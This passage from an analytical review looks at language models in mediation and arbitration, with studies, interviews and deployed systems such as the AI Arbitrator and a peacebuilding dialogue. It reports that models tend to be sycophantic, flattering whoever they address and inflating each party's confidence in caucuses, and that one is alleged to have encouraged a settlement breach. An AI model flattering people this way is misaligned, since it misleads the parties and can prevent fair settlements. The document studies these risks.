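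The tendency may depend on whom the model is addressing as well as on what it has heard. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models judged the same actions and opinions when replying to the user and when making an independent assessment. The replies to users were more agreeable or non-committal. A mediation platform might therefore get a more candid assessment if a separate copy of the model, which never talks to the parties, evaluated what they said.

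### The caucus problem

In a caucus, a model mediator would be in much the same position as a chatbot giving personal advice, because it would be alone with one party who wanted its support. It could flatter each party in turn, and even if it flattered both equally, this could prevent a settlement.

Suppose a tenant claims £1,000 from her landlord, and going to court would cost each of them £100, whoever wins. If both think she has an even chance of winning, she should accept anything above £400 (£500 less her costs) and he should pay anything up to £600 (£500 plus his), so any sum in between would suit both.

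If the model's encouragement makes each of them 15 percentage points more confident, the tenant thinks she has a 65 per cent chance of winning and wants at least £550. The landlord thinks the tenant has a 35 per cent chance and will pay at most £450, so no sum satisfies both. A swap test would not detect this problem, because the model treated the two parties alike.

Human mediators often use a caucus, a private meeting with one party, to make that party more realistic about a weak case. The students who used Bergen and Kraus's flattering preparation system seemed to become more entrenched instead.

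Still, studies of personal advice don't show that a model mediator would behave this way. The models in those studies received one account and an implicit request for support, whereas a mediator would usually have both accounts and instructions to stay neutral. The second account could reveal what the first left out, and Suttle and Lillis expect little sycophancy once both sides are arguing. But in a mediation with caucuses, the model hears one party first and may tell them their claim is reasonable before hearing the other party's private account. Klem and Peters do not test this, because each narrator had a fresh conversation and no model saw both stories.

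A closer test would have the same model hold both caucuses, remembering the first during the second, and then repeat the dispute with the order reversed. If the first party to speak consistently received better terms, the model would be committing too early. The researcher could also ask each party before and after the caucus how likely they were to win in court, to see whether the model had made them overconfident.

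### Testing a mediator's impartiality directly

A direct test would start with a complete record of a dispute, up to the point where the mediator has to respond. The researcher would make copies that differ only in the parties' names, genders or nationalities, and have the model continue each one. Because the parties' words would be the same in every copy, any systematic difference would come from the model. Three things would need measuring:

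- The terms proposed. The researcher would calculate what each proposal was worth to each party, in money or in points based on their priorities.
- The concessions requested. These include requests made privately in a caucus, which the final proposal might not reveal.
- The tone towards each party. Raters who did not know which version they were reading would judge how far the mediator acknowledged, challenged or blamed each side.

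All three are necessary because a model could be fair in one respect and unfair in another. It might propose £500 whether the tenant was a man or a woman, but press only the male tenant to admit damaging the carpet. It might also sympathise with a party while steering her towards poor terms.

Giving the model identical copies of a dispute would show how much its proposals vary by chance. If the difference between proposals for two copies that differ only in the claimant's gender had a standard deviation of £150, the average difference over 100 disputes would have a standard error of £15. An average gap of £40 between male and female claimants would then be hard to attribute to chance.

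None of the studies discussed so far has made this comparison. Levy and colleagues swapped the parties' identities but asked only who was right, while Si and colleagues measured tone towards a single wrongdoer. Hale and Gratch had a model propose terms in a real exchange but did not repeat the dispute with the identities swapped. The recorded jersey disputes already provide much of the material for a test. They include both parties' priorities, and a researcher could add names and have a model write the next message.

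## Evidence from working mediators and systems in use

In the jersey experiments, the mediator lost a bonus of a few dollars if the mediation failed. Parties to a real mediation can lose a house or a business, and some of them lie or stall. The mediator is often a trained professional, and much of what the parties say has to stay confidential. Interviews and reports on systems in use reflect these conditions, but they seldom include a control group. Because of confidentiality, researchers also depend mostly on what participants choose to tell them.

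### What professional mediators want from a model

Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 16 mediators in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates between May 2024 and February 2025. They asked which parts of the job AI could help with, which parts it should leave to people, and what tool the mediators would like to have, even if it seemed magical. They did not show the mediators any software, so the answers are mostly about imagined tools.

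| What mediators wanted from AI | Mediators (of 21) |
|---|---|
| Help during a session, without taking over | 16 |
| A check on whether the parties' expectations are realistic | 16 |
| Live notes and suggested questions | 10 |
| A draft of the final agreement | 8 |
| Charts of the parties' positions | 6 |
| A draft agenda | 4 |

Because the questions were open-ended, these figures probably show how many people raised an idea, and people who didn't mention it might also have liked it. One mediator said that drafting an agreement can take seven hours, for example when a divorcing couple will keep owning a house together and decide years later whether to sell it. Another wanted to automate voicemails and consent forms.

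More surprisingly, Sophie, a divorce mediator, wanted AI to give parties a reality check. She said that people sometimes overestimate how well they would do in another process, and that she can't tell them so but AI could give them a probability. She would in effect remain facilitative and leave evaluation to the software. Parties might then base their decisions on the model's forecast, even though a model's verdict can depend on which side's account it is given first.

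Lina, a business mediator, described a case in which AI suggested a settlement figure. The figure became an anchor that the parties could not move away from, and the talks stalled. In the lease dispute described by the Program on Negotiation, the mediator avoided this problem by keeping ChatGPT's figure of $275,000 secret. The landlord was asking for $550,000, and the guarantor of the lease refused to pay more than $120,000. If both had seen the figure, the landlord might have treated it as a minimum and the guarantor might have taken it as a sign of bias. Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?* predicts instead that most people would have no faith in the number. An experiment could test both ideas by showing the figure to a random half of the parties.

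Using AI may also affect the mediator. Santa Clara University's *Presentation on AI and Mediation February 2026* (2026) quotes a mediator with 25 years of practice who stopped using AI because it was "killing the skills that made me a mediator". The mediator felt less involved in a case after delegating the reading of the documents, an effect that counting the hours saved would not measure.

### Whom the software would serve

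Several interviewees had dealt with people who did not want a settlement. Noah, another business mediator, described lawyers who came to posture, and said he tries to keep them in the background and talk to the executives who can decide. Deception can be harder to spot. Ivy's half-hour session with a couple seemed to go well, until the husband wrote to say that his wife was verbally abusive and that they could not do this together. Ivy said she would not have noticed otherwise. A model with only a transcript of the session would have had even less information than she did.

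Garcia Ayala and colleagues used cases like these to imagine three AI assistants and work out how each might fail. They have not built or tested any of them. One assistant would chart each side's position and highlight the range of terms both would accept. Suppose a company's executives would pay up to £300,000 and the claimant would accept £250,000, but the company's lawyer insists on paying no more than £50,000. If the software used the lawyer's figure, the chart would show a gap of £200,000, when the two sides' positions actually overlap by £50,000. The mediator could tell it to ignore the lawyer, but would then appear to be taking sides.

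Another assistant would screen for partner violence and tell the mediator to stop if the risk seemed too high. Ana, a divorce mediator, has had clients who knew about the danger and still chose mediation, giving up some of their legal rights to leave the marriage quickly. Stopping would leave such a client facing a long court case. The assistant might also misread a calm abuser as cooperative and a frightened victim as unstable. The researchers note that existing screening tools detect as few as 30 per cent of cases.

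These examples illustrate what the researchers call the prioritisation challenge. The mediator, each party, the institution and whoever pays for the software may want different things from it, and it can't satisfy them all. A mediator might want software that moves the parties towards a deal, while a party with a strong case might do better by waiting. Commercial incentives could determine whose interests come first without anyone openly deciding. If developers judged the software by mediators' satisfaction, it might learn to agree with mediators. If they charged per agreement, it might favour quick deals, which would help whichever party was better placed to decide quickly. A model's tendency to side with the person it is talking to would add to the problem.

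The researchers suggest giving the software narrower tasks, such as finding evidence of coercion in a session or working out what would happen if one party refused the terms. This would leave more of the judgement to the mediator, who could still miss whatever the software failed to find.

### Joint statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The best-documented use of a language model in a serious real conflict involved group statements. From April to July 2024, during the war in Gaza, a team worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, to find common ground among Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe the procedure:

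1. Participants answered questions anonymously online and voted on one another's answers. Software estimated the votes they had not cast.
2. Two ranking methods picked out answers likely to have support on every side.
3. A version of GPT-4 extracted the distinct ideas from these answers and wrote a short statement of each, keeping the participants' own words where it could.
4. Language experts checked the statements, and a group with members from all sides revised them until it considered them fair.
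5. All the participants voted on the final statements.

The team ran the procedure separately with Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, and then with all three groups together. It treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side because they might not fully identify with either of the other two. About 100 people took part in the separate rounds and about 120 in the joint one.

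In the separate rounds, people were asked what they would not accept from the other side. One of the Israeli participants' red lines was any justification of the attack of 7 October 2023. Some people then worried that this would rule out explaining why the attack had happened. The facilitators and stakeholders from both sides agreed that claiming the attack was morally right would cross the line, but analysing its causes would not. People worked out this distinction without the model, and it may have helped the joint round as much as any of the drafting did.

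To keep the largest group from dominating, the team scored each statement by the percentage who agreed with it on the side where agreement was lowest. This is the Rawlsian rule from the precursor to the Habermas Machine, applied to groups instead of individuals. If 98, 95 and 70 per cent of the people on three sides agreed with a statement, it would score 70, regardless of the size of each side.

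The joint round produced five demands to world leaders, which scored between 90 and 94 per cent, and five messages to people in the region, which scored between 84 and 96 per cent. Recognising both peoples' right to self-determination scored highest, and demanding an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion scored lowest. For each statement, Konya and colleagues published only the lowest score among the three sides, partly because results for each side could help someone who wanted to sow division. All three sides therefore reached at least 84 per cent on every published statement, but nobody outside the project can tell how far apart they were.

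Konya and colleagues say that participants "universally" ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages as the first demand, but their scores imply that between 76 and 88 per cent did. The researchers gave a statement one point for a first place, half a point for a second and less for lower places, and the ceasefire demand averaged 0.88. The share is 76 per cent if everyone else ranked it second, and higher if some ranked it lower.

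The participants were also self-selected. They were already committed to peacebuilding and willing to join this project in the middle of a war. If one adult in a hundred would join such a dialogue, and 90 per cent of those who joined endorsed a statement, support among all adults could be anywhere from 0.9 to 99.9 per cent, depending on the views of the other 99. Adding more peacebuilders would hardly narrow that range. Konya and colleagues say clearly that their results do not represent the views of Israelis and Palestinians in general.

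The statements were selected too. The procedure looked for ideas that all sides already liked, and the researchers published only statements intended for an outside audience. So high agreement was to be expected, and without a vote beforehand it isn't evidence that anyone's views changed. Konya and colleagues also warn that ranking by agreement favours bland statements over ones concrete enough for a peace deal.

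The project shows that people on opposite sides of a war can use a model's drafts when human reviewers and a final vote can reject them. The researchers say that drafting took a few hours, whereas negotiating such a text among several groups can take months, but they did not compare the two directly.

### The AI Arbitrator

The closest example of a large institution using a model to resolve disputes comes from arbitration. The American Arbitration Association introduced its AI Arbitrator in late 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that a person can decide from documents alone. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* reports that the association developed it with QuantumBlack, part of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. (An award is an arbitrator's decision.)

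The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes arbitration software that both parties must opt in to using. They submit their arguments and evidence, and the software summarises them. The parties can correct the summaries and comment on them. The software then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis, revises the draft where necessary and issues the final award. The parties never see the software's analysis or draft award.

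The association claims that costs are 35 to 45 per cent lower and that cases finish 20 to 25 per cent faster. These are its own figures, which it calls early, and it doesn't give the number of cases or the method behind them. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) says the comparison is with conventional arbitrations that also rely only on documents. That comparison is sensible, but parties who opt in may have simpler disputes or get on better with each other. The figures also don't measure whether the awards are right.

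That depends heavily on what the human arbitrator does with the draft. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er worries that the software could entrench biases from past awards, and that the arbitrator could become a "passive endorser" of its drafts. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award for relying too much on AI, and raises the problem of detecting such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors.

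The association could provide some evidence by publishing how often its arbitrators change the outcome in a draft. A low rate would be ambiguous, since the drafts might be good. A stronger test would be to put deliberate mistakes into some drafts of old cases and count how many the arbitrators catch. The choice of model for writing the drafts would also matter, since different models found for different parties in some claims in the Kleros test.

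Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports plans to extend the system to other kinds of dispute, though the association considers it unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complicated facts, both of which are often present in mediations. The association's Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology, could have more effect on settlement talks. Before filing a case, a party can use it to get a non-binding forecast of how an arbitrator might decide. A realistic forecast could encourage a settlement, but if each side supplied only its own version of events, both might receive overly favourable forecasts.

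### Clients who bring their own chatbots

Lawyers already report something similar with ordinary chatbots. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys complain that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, supplies wrong or irrelevant case law and makes clients second-guess their lawyers. Hatley (2026), in *When the client brings ChatGPT to the consultation*, writes that family-law clients now arrive with their own custody proposals and agreements for dividing assets.

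In November 2026, the British firm HCR Law warned in *Can I Use AI To Help With My Dispute?* that parties may become more entrenched if both rely on chatbots that tell them what they want to hear. It also cited the Legal Ombudsman's view that AI can make a complaint clearer, but can also add length and legal jargon and make it harder to resolve. Mediation Magazine's *MedAItion* argues that people without lawyers are especially at risk because they often cannot check what a chatbot tells them.

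The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT induced Graciela Dela Torre to breach a settlement agreement. According to Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure*, she settled a disability claim against the insurer in 2024 and tried to reopen it a year later. FBT Gibbons' *Chatbots, Counsel, And Caution* (2026) explains that she dismissed her lawyers because they declined to challenge the settlement, then turned to ChatGPT. These are one side's allegations, and she doubted the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT.

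The lawyers' accounts fit the example of the tenant and landlord whose overconfidence left no sum that both would accept, but none measures how often AI prevents a settlement. Lawyers are also likely to remember clients who argued with them, and may never meet people who used a chatbot to settle a claim alone. They have a commercial interest too, since clients who trust chatbots may pay for less legal advice. A survey could compare settlement rates for clients who did and did not consult a chatbot, but people with stronger views about their case may be more likely to consult one. Randomly offering some clients a balanced assessment of their case would be a better test.

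### Confidentiality

A party who prepares with a chatbot may also be creating evidence for the other side. National Law Review's *How Not to Use AI with Your Lawyer* (2026) describes *United States v. Heppner*, in which a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents a criminal defendant had made with a consumer AI platform. The platform's privacy policy allowed it to use people's inputs for training and share them with third parties, so the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Hatley writes in North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026) that litigants have since used the ruling to obtain the AI prompts of both clients and lawyers.

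Suppose a tenant demanding £1,000 tells a chatbot that she would accept £400. If the landlord's lawyer obtained the conversation, she would lose most of her bargaining power. She could tell a human mediator the same thing in a caucus and ask the mediator to keep it confidential.

*Heppner* was a criminal case about legal privilege, so it does not settle how courts would treat a model that mediates. Rules protecting mediation might cover such a model, and a platform that promised not to share or train on what people wrote would differ from the one in *Heppner*. The parties would still need to know who can read their caucus messages and how long the company keeps them. The model would also have to use each side's secrets to find acceptable terms without revealing those secrets to the other side.

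### Settlement rates

Sullivan, Shack and Henry, in *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR*, write that courts and mediators are adopting AI tools, including some that generate settlement proposals, hoping they will help. Companies have also begun to sell machine mediators. According to Steven Nappi's *AI Mediation — Ethically Questionable?*, a start-up launched one at an American Bar Association technology show in 2025. None of the sources cited here gives a settlement rate for a model mediator in use, although companies may hold such figures privately.

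Even a published rate could mislead. Suppose a court offers a model mediator in 100 disputes, both parties accept it in 40, and 28 of those settle. The company could advertise a settlement rate of 70 per cent, but only 28 of the 100 disputes would have settled through the model. The 40 pairs who accepted might have settled as often with a human mediator, or with none. To find out, the court could ask parties in advance whether they would accept either kind of mediator, then randomly choose the kind for those who agreed.
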